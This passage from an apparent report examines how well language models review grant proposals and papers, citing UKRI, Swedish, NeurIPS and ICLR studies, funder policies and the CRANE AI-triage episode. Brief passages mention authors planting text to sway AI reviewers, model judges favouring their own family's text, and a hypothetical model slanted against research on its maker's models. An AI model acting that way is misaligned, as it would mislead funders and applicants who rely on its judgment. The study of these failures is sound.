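For that test, Thelwall and colleagues based their instructions on the criteria that UKRI publishes for applicants and reviewers. They told the model to act as an expert academic reviewer, listed what a human reviewer must consider (such as whether the work is timely and whether the method suits the aims) and had it score each proposal on the reviewers' scale of 1 to 6. They wrote a short and a long version of these instructions and combined each with five slightly different wordings of the request. The model therefore scored each proposal ten times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

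The researchers repeated the readings because a model chooses its words partly at random and may give the same proposal a 4 on one reading and a 5 on the next. A proposal with four 4s and a 5 averages 4.2, slightly ahead of one with five 4s. For the best model in the study, using ten readings instead of five raised the correlation with the average reviewer from 0.24 to 0.26. Averaging would not remove a preference that the model shows on every reading, such as one for fashionable topics.

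The last step is to convert the average marks into ranks, because models tend to give high marks that vary little. In the largest of the four calls, human reviewers gave an average mark of 4.09 with a standard deviation of 0.83, while the best model's average was 4.86 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The model rated nearly every proposal highly, but its ranking could still be useful, so the researchers measured how closely it matched the reviewers' ranking.

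### The test on 2,267 British proposals

The proposals came from four open calls in 2023, two from each research council. UKRI let the researchers work on them only inside a secure computer system with no internet connection. That ruled out commercial models that run on their makers' computers, so the researchers tested six small or medium-sized "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, did best. The version with one billion parameters did much worse.

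The table gives Gemma's rank correlations with human scores, beside the correlations between people doing the same job.

| Compared with | Gemma 3 27B | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| The outside reviewers' average | 0.26 | – |
| One outside reviewer | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| The panel members' average | 0.17 | – |
| One panel member | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The fair comparison is between the model's 0.19 and the reviewers' 0.24, and by that measure the model had not caught up. Its 0.26 came from comparing it with an average of reviewers, which is easier to match than a single reviewer.

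By the reliability formula, one reviewer's score should correlate with the average score of a very large pool of reviewers at the square root of the reliability, which is √0.24 or about 0.49. The model's correlation with that average should be its correlation with one reviewer (0.186 before rounding) divided by 0.49, or about 0.38. The model should then correlate at about 0.26 with the average of three reviewers, which is what the researchers observed.

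If a council has two human reviews of a proposal, their average correlates with the pool's verdict at about 0.62. Adding a third reviewer would raise this to 0.70, while adding the model instead would raise it to about 0.66. On this evidence, the model adds roughly half as much as a third reviewer, though this estimate treats rank correlations as ordinary ones and assumes the pool's verdict is the right target.

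The gap among panel members looks much wider, but they had all read the outside reviews before scoring, while the model was given only the proposal. They also scored only shortlisted proposals, whose narrower range of quality lowers any correlation.

UKRI also gave the model only two sections of each proposal, the vision and the approach, although the instructions also covered the team, the costs and the ethics. Human reviewers read everything, including who was applying, and the applicant is what reviewers agree about most. Thelwall and colleagues therefore regard their correlations as conservative. They calculate that, if the reviewers' averages are right about which of two proposals is better, someone choosing by Gemma's score would pick the better one 57 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess.

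### What a model can do with a summary

Sandström and Thelwall had already tried several models on 142 applications from the Swedish fellowship competition of 1994, in which applicants with ties to the committee had an advantage. They scanned the paper applications, translated the Swedish ones with Gemma and checked every translation by hand. They removed personal information and repeatedly told the models that the year was 1994, to keep them from marking the science down as out of date. Each model read each application five times and scored the research question, the method and the applicant's competence from 0 to 4.

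Gemma again did best, with scores that had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' average when it saw only the title and summary. The correlation fell to 0.24 when it also saw the main text. None of the five models that could handle both versions did better with the full text. These differences are uncertain, because a correlation of this size from 142 applications has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. Sandström and Thelwall conclude only that neither version was clearly better.

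Even if the models score proposals just as well from the summary alone as with the main text, that is a reason to doubt them. The main text explains the experiments, and a reviewer who checked whether they could answer the question ought to gain something from reading it. Sandström and Thelwall call the scores "pattern-based guesses". A summary reveals the topic, the kind of method and the applicant's fluency, and a model could pick up which of these features tend to appeal to experts. The models' marks for the applicant's competence also correlated with the experts' marks, although the text the models read had no personal information in it.

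More charitable explanations are that the scanned texts lacked their figures and that models may reason less well over long documents. The Dutch experiment on early-career awards suggested that people may not need the full text either, but those panellists at least had each applicant's CV. If a score depends on the summary alone, an applicant can raise it by rewriting a single paragraph.

In 26 cases two Swedish panels had scored the same application, and their scores correlated at 0.62, nearly twice Gemma's best correlation. The models' overall scores correlated with one another at 0.34 on average but with the experts' at only 0.22. The models' scores evidently reflect some shared standard of quality that the experts' scores do not, so adding a second model gives a funder less new information than adding a second person would.

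### Flaws planted in six proposals

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model notices what is wrong with a plan, which correlations with reviewers can't show. They took six real computer science applications from their own university and devised 42 changes, each meant to make an application worse in one respect. For example, they removed the justification for a budget or squeezed the timetable into an unrealistic period. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, then reviewed the altered applications, and three other models judged whether each review had pointed out the planted flaw.

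The researchers compared three ways of using the reviewing model. In the first, it read the call, the guidance and the whole proposal in a single pass, often more than 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the second, it reviewed four groups of sections separately. In the third, it played a panel of five characters, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic. Each character wrote a review and ranked the others' reviews without knowing who had written them, and a "chair" then combined the results. The table shows how often the reviews clearly identified the flaw, calculated from Thorne and colleagues' counts.

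| Kind of flaw | Single pass | Section by section | Simulated panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the funding call | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Budget | 26% | 36% | 25% |
| Timetable | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Expected impact | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Team's competence | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| All flaws | 15% | 28% | 14% |

The highest figures are for mismatches with the call, but the researchers created those by altering the call, not the proposal. They suspect the model had seen many such calls in training, so an odd one stood out. No method caught an acronym whose explanation the researchers had deleted. They think models work out the meaning from context, which helps an ordinary reader but is a weakness in a reviewer, who should ask what the applicant means.

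Scores also varied between repeated readings of the same proposal. The reliability of one reading was 0.14 for the single pass, 0.11 for the simulated panel and 0.50 for the section-by-section method. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of ten readings at 0.14 would have a reliability of about 0.62, which is a good reason to average scores, as Thelwall's team did.

The simulated panel used far more computing than the single pass and did no better. Thorne and colleagues attribute this to the length of the document, and conclude that dividing it up helps more than adding roles. They did not test that explanation, and two features of the design may have contributed. All five characters were the same model under different instructions, so the sceptic probably missed any flaw that the cost analyst missed. The chair also gave less weight to unusual comments, so it could have dropped a flaw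 that only one character had noticed.

Experienced UKRI reviewers judged most of the models' comments valid. But the comments focused heavily on compliance issues, such as data protection and environmental sustainability, which human reviewers seldom raised in detail. The reviewers also agreed with the models' praise much more than with their criticism, which would be a problem if a funder used the models to reject proposals.

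The 28% is hard to interpret because nobody gave the damaged proposals to human reviewers, who might also overlook a missing acronym or fail to add up a budget. And all the results come from six proposals in one subject, reviewed by one model.

### Whether newer models do better

The models in these studies were small enough for a funder or university to run on its own machines, and much stronger models now exist. There appears to be no public test comparing a leading 2026 model's scores with those of a real grant panel, probably mainly because proposals are confidential and the strongest commercial models run on computers the funder doesn't control.

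The closest evidence comes from *FundingClaw* (2026), a system that writes proposals. Three recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote applications on ten topics and then scored their own and one another's work. All three ranked Claude's proposals first, DeepSeek's a close second and GPT-5.5's well behind. At least GPT-5.5 did not favour its own work, giving its proposals 48% of the available marks and Claude's 68%. However, no human panel scored the proposals, and the Swedish test had already shown that models can agree with one another more than they agree with experts.

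The evidence on AI review is further along for finished papers than for grant proposals. Two Harvard researchers asked former journal editors to compare reviews written by people with reviews written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, and the editors preferred the AI review in 87% of pairs, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*. The editors judged the quality of the written reviews, and writing a good review is a different skill from predicting whether an experiment will work.

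A better model has room to improve on Gemma. One that perfectly predicted the reviewer pool's verdict would correlate at 0.49 with a single UKRI reviewer, compared with 0.19 for Gemma. But a more capable model is not necessarily a better reviewer. Two "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer, did worse than Gemma on the British proposals, although they ran with only one of the two sets of instructions. Sandström and Thelwall cite earlier research in which medium-sized models did nearly as well as large commercial ones at academic evaluation. That research predates the current generation of models, so it is unclear whether more capable models would review better.

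### More applications, some of them written by AI

Much of funders' interest in AI reviewers comes from the growing number of applications. At UKRI, competitive applications have nearly doubled since 2017 while the award rate has fallen from 36% to 19%, according to figures that Thorne and colleagues cite. The ERC's latest round of grants for early-career scientists, called Starting Grants, received 7,710 applications, 60% more than a year earlier. The planned budget also fell, so about 5% of applicants can expect a grant, compared with nearly 9% in the previous round.

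Mari Moora, a vice rector at the University of Tartu who has sat on an ERC panel, blames AI for much of the rise in applications. In ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*, she says she reviewed far more applications that seemed largely written by AI than before, and that she could tell because they were dull and lacked original ideas. People write dull applications too, so this is weak evidence of how many AI wrote. The ERC had also widened eligibility from scientists two to seven years past the doctorate to anyone up to ten years past it, which would have brought in many more applicants by itself.

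AI cannot explain the whole British increase either, since the increase began years before ChatGPT. Salmon attributes the pressure partly to AI and partly to tighter finances, which leave universities competing for fewer opportunities. NIH does not mention AI in the notice reporting its record volume. Still, a tool like *FundingClaw* can draft an application from a short brief, and a scientist who can apply in an afternoon has less reason to hold back a weak idea.

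NIH has tried to limit this with rules for applicants. Under a notice in the Federal Register (2025), it will not treat an application "substantially developed" by AI as the applicant's original idea, and if it detects AI use after making an award, it may refer the case for investigation as research misconduct. The rule depends on detecting AI use, and staff who cannot judge the science are not well placed to tell whose idea it was.

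### What funders are trying

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona has gone furthest in using AI to assess proposals. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes its scheme, in which AI screens biomedical applications before full review. Two human experts quickly read the lowest-scoring ones, and the foundation rejects an application at this stage only if the AI and both experts judge it weak. All other applications get three detailed reviews. Sandström and Thelwall report that this has slightly reduced the number of reviews.

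Models like those in the British study need a human check. Suppose a model with Gemma's correlation of 0.26 flags the bottom 30 of 100 proposals. On average, it would flag between three and four of the 20 that human reviewers would have ranked highest. Random selection would flag six of them, and one extra human reviewer would flag about three. The model is therefore nearly as good a screen as one person, but neither is good enough to reject proposals alone. If each of the two experts would call a top-20 proposal that the model had flagged weak a quarter of the time, and their errors were independent, the scheme would lose one of the best 20 only about once every four or five funding calls.

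The same safeguard limits the savings. If the two experts confirmed 12 of the 30 rejections, the foundation would save 36 of 300 full reviews but pay for 60 quick ones. The experts' errors may not be independent either, because people who see only proposals the AI scored poorly will be inclined to look for faults. The foundation could guard against this by mixing in some proposals the AI scored well.

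UKRI has not yet let AI influence a decision. Its plan, announced in September 2026, starts with a trial that will compare AI's assessments of past applications with the councils' decisions. The UK Metascience Unit, which is helping to run the trial, has also given about £200,000 to a 12-month project to test AI in four roles, according to KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*: screening out weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, summarising the human reviews, and scoring separate criteria with specialist "agents". Only the first role has much support in the Innovation Research Caucus' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), a review written for UKRI. It recommends AI for administrative stages such as pre-screening and advises against it for peer review or final decisions.

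The retrospective trial cannot harm applicants, but UKRI will need a sensible benchmark. If two sets of three human reviewers would agree on about nine of 20 winners, an AI that picked nine of the past winners would do as well as a second set of reviewers. A model with Gemma's correlation would pick about six, and a random draw four. UKRI also publishes details of the projects it funds, so a recent model may have read about the winners in training. Sandström and Thelwall thought this unlikely to matter for their Swedish applications, because models rarely recall details of individual academic documents. The risk is greater with the largest models, and UKRI could avoid it by using applications decided after the model's training ended.

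The Estonian Research Council is running a similar comparison on projects that experts have already evaluated. Moora wrote to the council with objections, which ERR News' *Prorector* reported in November. She asked what task the AI would do, where the data would go and what criteria the council would use to judge the results. She also asked whether AI would treat all fields and unconventional ideas fairly, and warned that researchers might start writing for the algorithm instead of for experts.

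The council's director, Kristiina Tõnnisson, replied that the trial was meant to answer such questions. The lead scientists had checked that nobody on their teams objected, she said, and the models run in closed environments. The council chose general language models because systems built for Estonia did considerably worse. It hopes to draw its first conclusions before Christmas.

Moora's hardest question was about appeals. A human expert declares her conflicts of interest and risks her reputation, but it is difficult to establish why an AI reached its verdict, which makes a rejection hard to challenge in law. In one extreme American case, officials had used ChatGPT to pick out humanities grants for cancellation by asking whether each description related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The government argued that ChatGPT had made the decisions. IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT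 to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reported that the judge rejected this, calling ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", and blocked the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants. The officials were not using ChatGPT to judge quality, but a funder that rejected an application on an AI's score could still expect a court to hold the funder responsible for the reasons.

### The rules for human reviewers

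Funders are testing AI themselves, but most forbid their reviewers to use it. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars its reviewers from using generative AI, including language models, in peer review. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* bars reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools that NSF has not approved, because the information could reach a third party. NSF said it would revisit the policy as the technology changed.

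The ERC's rules are the most recent and most detailed. In March 2026 the ERC (2026) decided that reviewers may not use AI to summarise a proposal, assess its merit or draft an evaluation, and may not upload any part of it to an outside system. They may use AI in limited ways that don't compromise their responsibility.

A model running on the funder's own computers, like the one in the British study, would meet NSF's objection by keeping proposals confidential. It would not satisfy the ERC, which holds that reviewers must not delegate their judgment to anyone or anything.

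Bans on AI use are hard to enforce because the funder receives only the finished review. In September the appeals committee of the Croatian Science Foundation said it had reasonable grounds to suspect that some reviewers had used AI to write their reports, according to srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte*. Sandström and Thelwall say that reviewers often get help from AI even when their instructions forbid it. A funder may therefore think it has three independent opinions when two came from the same model.

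NSF's December 2025 memorandum also told program officers to "maximize their use of available automated merit review tools", especially to find proposals to return without review (quoted in Inside Higher Ed, 2025). An officer may therefore use software on a proposal that an outside reviewer may not upload to a chatbot. This difference makes sense if NSF controls the tools and uses them for formal checks. It would be harder to defend if the tools judged merit, because applicants would then face an AI reviewer that nobody had tested in public.

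### Whether agreement is the right test

The case for AI triage rests mainly on volume and speed. UKRI wants to halve its processing times by 2031, and an AI reviewer worth half a human reviewer is useful to a council that cannot find enough people. Thelwall and colleagues also suggest using AI scores alone where expert time would cost too much relative to the grant. Their figure of 57 to 61% supports their proposal to replace a lottery with AI scores, provided the human reviewers' rankings are worth matching.

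They also propose using AI to check for bias. This would work badly for a single application. With a correlation of 0.19, the model and a reviewer would differ by more than two standard deviations on about 12% of proposals, compared with about 10% for two human reviewers, so most of the flagged differences would be ordinary disagreement. A funder would learn more by comparing groups over several hundred applications. If reviewers' marks exceeded the AI's by more for applicants with ties to the panel than for everyone else, the funder would have good grounds for an inquiry. The AI would need to read the proposals without names, and because it has biases of its own, a gap would not prove that the reviewers were biased.

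These findings are open to question because researchers have judged AI reviewers by their agreement with human reviewers, who barely agree with one another and whose scores predict results only weakly. A model that copied the average reviewer perfectly would also give novel work low marks, and one that recognised good ideas better than reviewers do would look worse because it disagreed with them. Thelwall and colleagues argue that there is no real alternative to this standard and that experts at least have specialist knowledge. They add that people may respond better than a model to something new, such as an unfamiliar virus.

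Their argument is reasonable for triage, which aims to find proposals that no reviewer would support, because reviewers agree most about weak proposals. It is much weaker near the funding line. Reviewers' rankings there are mostly noise, so a model's failure to reproduce them is little evidence about the model's quality.

Planting flaws in proposals avoids the problem because the researchers know the right answer, but it tests only whether a reviewer can find defects. A better test is whether scores predict what the research later produces. Thelwall and colleagues mention a study of proposals to Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, in which older machine-learning methods predicted several project outcomes well, though nobody compared them with experts. Language models are harder to test this way because the training data of a 2026 model may include papers that came out of a 2015 proposal,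 so a high score for that proposal could reflect hindsight.

A funder that already awards grants by lottery could run a cleaner test. It could have a model score every proposal in the draw, keep the scores sealed until the funded projects had finished, and then check whether those the model scored highly did better than the rest. Because the lottery would pick the winners, neither the reviewers' ranking nor the model's could affect who got the money. The results would take years, though, and by then funders would be choosing among newer models.

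## AI reviewers judging AI research

Human panels make mistakes, so an AI reviewer's agreement with them does not show that its judgments are sound. This problem is worst when the proposal is about AI, because such proposals often aim to test, improve or replace the kind of model that would be scoring them, and the companies that make the strongest models have a stake in the results.

A model inherits a weakness of human panels if it learned the weakness from human reviews and shows it to about the same degree. It amplifies the weakness if it makes it larger or harder to correct. A weakness is new if human panels do not have it. Suppose a model learns from human reviewers who take one point off very novel proposals. If the model also takes off one point, it has inherited their conservatism, and if it takes off two, it has amplified it. If it takes off one point but scores proposals for every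 funder in the country, it has also amplified the conservatism, because applicants can no longer try a different panel. If it adds a point to any proposal that a similar model wrote, that weakness is new.

Most of the evidence comes from papers, since some journals and conferences publish their reviews and funders rarely do.

### Shared mistakes

Human reviewers disagree about AI research as much as they do about grant proposals. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Both times, one committee rejected about half the papers the other had accepted (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*).

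A single model looks much more consistent than human reviewers because a funder can average its scores from many readings of the same proposal until the average hardly changes. Whether this improves on human review depends on how often different models make the same mistake, compared with how often different people do.

Suppose each reviewer's score is the proposal's true value plus an error. The errors have variance s², and c is the correlation between the errors of any two reviewers. The error in the average of n scores then has variance

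(1/n²) × (n·s² + n(n − 1)·c·s²) = s²(c + (1 − c)/n)

The first term on the left adds up the reviewers' variances, and the second adds up the covariances between pairs of reviewers. As n grows, (1 − c)/n shrinks towards zero, but c does not change.

If the errors are independent, c is 0 and ten reviewers have an error variance of 0.1s². If c is 0.6, a figure chosen only for illustration, their error variance is 0.64s². One reviewer has a variance of s², so these ten are worth 1/0.64, or about 1.6, independent reviewers. A thousand would be worth less than 1.7. The table shows the equivalent numbers for other correlations.

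| Correlation between errors | 3 reviewers | 10 reviewers | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The usual measure of reliability, agreement between reviewers, cannot detect shared errors and even rises with them. Suppose the proposals' true values have a variance of 1 and each reviewer's errors do too. If the errors are independent, two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.5. If the errors correlate at 0.6, the scores correlate at 0.8. But the average score of ten such reviewers correlates with true value at only 0.78, compared with 0.95 for ten independent reviewers.

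People with the same training also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a rough comparison from forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people are worth 1.9 to 2.5. The size of the gap is uncertain because the human figures come from different questions and GPT-4o is now an old model.

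Newer models may not be more independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, covering 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. People would also agree more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. A funder that buys the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

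A vote among models doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of legal questions, models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting could not identify which one.

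The most careful evidence on AI reviewing comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues, who asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were about level with the best human.

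AI reviewers were much more alike than human reviewers. Pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers of the same paper made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Replacing one person on a panel with one model barely reduced the variety of criticisms, since an AI reviewer repeated a human reviewer's points about as often as another person did. But when three AI reviewers replaced all three people, they commented on 83% of the parts of the paper that people had criticised and made only 46% of the same criticisms.

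Two reviewers who find the same real flaw ought to agree, so a repeated criticism is not necessarily a shared error. But the models' mistakes also recurred. The scientists' most frequent complaint was that AI reviewers treated a field's normal practice as a flaw. GPT-5.2, for example, faulted a particle-physics paper for not publishing the details of its fits, which the collaboration at CERN routinely keeps internal. An applicant in such a field would face the same unfair objection from a whole panel of models.

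In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers score 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another large conference. The models' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with those of human reviewers. Averaging more models of the same kind would not close that gap. At those correlations, even the average of an unlimited number of models would correlate at only about 0.21 with one person's score (0.15 divided by the square root of 0.49). The Swedish fellowship test found a similar pattern.

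Baumann and colleagues also compared real reviews of 8,015 ICLR papers. The average human score separated accepted from rejected papers better than the average AI score (area under the curve of 0.82 against 0.71). This comparison favours people somewhat, because the organisers based their decisions partly on those human scores and most papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones.

AI review would therefore remove much of the scatter that makes a grant depend on who read the proposal, but every reviewer would share the remaining errors. A funder that looks only at agreement would mistake it for better decisions.

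### Whether models reward conventional work

To find out whether AI reviewers are conservative, a funder would need to run a version of the medical-school experiment in which people and models score the same proposals and a separate measure ranks the proposals by novelty. If the models penalized novelty as much as the people did, they would have inherited the bias, and if they penalized it more, they would have amplified it. No public test of this kind appears to exist for grant proposals, so the evidence is indirect.

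AI and human reviewers differ partly in what they comment on. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared human reviews of 1,441 papers from two AI conferences with reviews by GPT-5-mini. The human reviewers stressed novelty and clarity, while the model stressed empirical rigour and implementation and gave inflated marks to weaker papers. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) summarises other research in which models put technical soundness ahead of novelty and sometimes marked innovative work down. NIH spent years trying to stop its reviewers from basing their scores mainly on method, and a funder that adds a model to its panel could bring that emphasis back.

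*LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of AI review and revision, and found that some human-written papers scored badly every time. Real ICLR reviewers had given these papers about 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted one of them. This is weak evidence that AI reviewers are conservative, since the human reviewers were also lukewarm and the models may have given low scores for other reasons.

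Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) report a contrary result in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*. Their system extracts a paper's claims, searches for related work and compares the two step by step. On 182 ICLR submissions, its conclusions about novelty matched those of human reviewers 75% of the time, well ahead of simpler AI methods. So a model with the right procedure can often recognise what people call novel, though a reviewer can correctly call a proposal novel and still mark it down. This kind of system could supply the novelty measure that Boudreau and colleagues wanted reviewers to see. Its judgments would need to be stable first, and *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) describes language models' judgments of novelty as unstable.

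The evidence that models reward fluent writing is stronger. Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite the 60 ICLR papers without any new experiments, then had AI reviewers score both versions. Across 24 combinations of instructions and models, the rewritten papers gained an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale, and the rewriting cost about 25 cents a paper. It mostly changed the style, adding words such as "robust" and "consistent", but it sometimes added interpretations that the results did not support. Some of the papers may have become clearer, which a reviewer could fairly reward, but the science was the same, and half a point can matter a great deal to a proposal near the funding cutoff. Some authors have also written text specifically to sway AI reviewers, which most conferences forbid.

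The rewritten papers also became 6.5% more alike on the researchers' measure of similarity. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that papers with more signs of AI involvement tend to be less distinctive. If applicants write with AI and funders score with AI, both practices would push proposals in the same direction. Scientists may well adapt, as the ERC's rejected early-career applicants appeared to do.

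Having several human panels is one safeguard against conservatism, because a scientist whom NIH turns down can apply to a foundation whose reviewers may like the idea. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated how AI screening affects such second chances, using résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of the same pool of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would be rejected by all of them. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got no interview.

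Some of those applicants were rejected fairly, because they suited the job badly and every good screener should have turned them down. But if several funders used similar models, an unconventional proposal that one model wrongly scored low would get the same low score from the others. AI reviewers have probably inherited some conservatism, and how much they amplify it will depend partly on how many funders rely on them.

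### Whether models favour their own kind

An AI reviewer may favour some applicants because it has learned people's deference to famous names, because it scores text like its own more generously, or because its developer has an interest in the research.

A researcher can test whether an AI reviewer is biased by an applicant's name or university by changing those details and leaving the rest of the proposal alone. *Prestige over merit* (2025) applied a similar audit to GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. It also cites studies in which models favoured economics papers by men, well-known economists and authors at elite institutions, and machine-learning papers from highly ranked institutions. However, Shen et al. (2026) found that affiliation bias was largely absent from open-source models, although the models' decisions were too inaccurate for the researchers to recommend using them unsupervised.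 Where the bias exists, it is inherited, and a funder can reduce it by removing names before the model reads the proposal. Removing names helps less with a human panel in a small field, because the members often recognise the work.

Bias toward AI-written papers is hard to test for, because AI reviewers may give those papers higher marks simply for being better. In *LLM-REVal*, several different AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above comparable papers by people. People who compared the 15 pairs with the widest score gaps preferred the human-written paper 57% of the time and the AI-written one 33% of the time. This is a small sample, and pairs chosen for the largest disagreements will tend to include the reviewers' worst mistakes.

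A much larger 2026 study, of more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, points the other way. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, it found that differences in quality explained why AI-assisted reviews seemed to favor AI-assisted papers. But it also found that reviews written entirely by AI gave scores that varied little and distinguished good papers from bad ones less well, while human reviewers who used AI were less lenient.

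Baumann and colleagues found that GPT reviewers rewarded rewritten papers more than Claude did. GPT models had done all the rewriting, so they took this as consistent with models preferring their own text. They would also have needed papers rewritten by Claude to tell self-preference from general generosity. In *FundingClaw*, GPT-5.5 scored its own proposals well below Claude's. The evidence that models favour text from their own family is therefore mixed. There is better evidence that they favour polished text in general.

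Kim, Garg and colleagues found a way favouritism could arise without any preference for a style. When they used one model to mark other models' answers, it gave too much credit to less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. An AI reviewer could similarly overrate an AI-written research plan that rests on a mistaken assumption the reviewer shares.

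The Harvard comparison of AI and human reviews shows how hard it is to use AI judges to settle which are better. Gary King and Steven Worthington run rapidPeer, a service that pays scholars to review drafts before journal submission, and they had expected to find good reasons to keep its human reviewers. As Inside Higher Ed reported, they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers, had Claude Opus write a review to match each, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to pick the better of each pair. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review every time. Three former journal editors preferred the AI review 87% of the time, but they judged only ten randomly chosen pairs.

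The editors' verdicts are good evidence that the AI reviews were useful, but if each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% means 26 of 30 verdicts, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. The AI judge added little because it never preferred a human review, so it missed the few that the editors thought were better. King and Worthington used a judge from a different company, which guards against a model favouring its own text but not against models favouring a style they share. Their paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

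They suggest that a journal could drop routine human review and have the editor read the paper, an AI review of it and the author's response. They also warn that AI tends towards conventional and majority opinions and could make science more uniform. On the third kind of favouritism, King asked, "Should OpenAI and Anthropic be deciding what's good science?"

Suppose a researcher applies for a grant to test whether a company's AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated, and the funder uses one of those models to review the proposal. If the model gave it a low score, neither the applicant nor the funder could tell whether the design was poor or the model's training had biased it against such research. NIH would bar an employee of the company from scoring the application, but no equivalent rule covers the company's models.

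Ordinary recusal deals badly with this new conflict. Switching to a competitor's model may only reverse the bias, since a competitor could gain from research that embarrasses the first company. Running an open-weight model on the funder's own computers prevents the developer from seeing proposals or altering the model later, but doesn't remove whatever the developer trained into it. The best model in the British test, for example, came from Google.

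No public evidence shows that any developer has slanted a model in this way, and most would lose more if caught than they would gain from doing it. A funder could easily test for the bias by writing pairs of proposals that are identical except for the company whose model they would examine, then having models from each company score both versions. A few hundred readings could show whether a model consistently marks down proposals to study its own maker's models. There appears to be no published test of this kind, and funders should want one before they let these models score research on AI safety.

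### The CRANE call

UKRI has said it will keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision", and its trial of AI assessment looks only at past applications. CRANE, a UKRI-funded network that supports cyber security researchers in British universities, moved much faster. In June 2026 it opened a call for pilot projects worth up to £50,000 each, from a total of about £580,000. The call's themes included AI systems that help people make decisions, and one suggested topic was how to avoid automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and keep "meaningful human control".

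In its call document, CRANE (2026) said it might use AI tools in "initial assessment". It also said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the award panel would make the final ranking. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported on 25 September that AI had rejected half of the proposals before any person saw them. Ten days later, after a backlash, CRANE promised to look again at every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

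The panel could still make the final ranking, as CRANE had promised, but only of proposals the AI had let through. An applicant could reasonably have read "initial assessment" as a first opinion for a human reviewer to consider. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, by contrast, the AI can only propose a rejection, and two experts must agree to it.

The British results give an idea of how many good proposals such a cut could lose. If a model with a correlation of 0.26 with human reviewers rejects the bottom half of 100 proposals, it will reject about seven of the 20 that human reviewers would have ranked highest. A random cut would reject ten. CRANE may have used a much better model, but nobody could know how much better without having people read at least a sample of the rejected half. CRANE had also invited "speculative and adventurous" proposals, where a model's errors are least understood. Its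 reassessment could now supply the missing evidence, if CRANE publishes how many of the rejected proposals the human reviewers would have funded.

### AI reviews at conferences

The organisers of AI conferences have more experience with AI review than funders do, and most have been more cautious about what the reviews may decide. AAAI, one of the field's main conferences, gave all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting an AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the system, which could run code and search the web, wrote all the AI reviews in less than 24 hours. The organisers then surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior scientists who oversee the reviewers, and got 5,834 responses.

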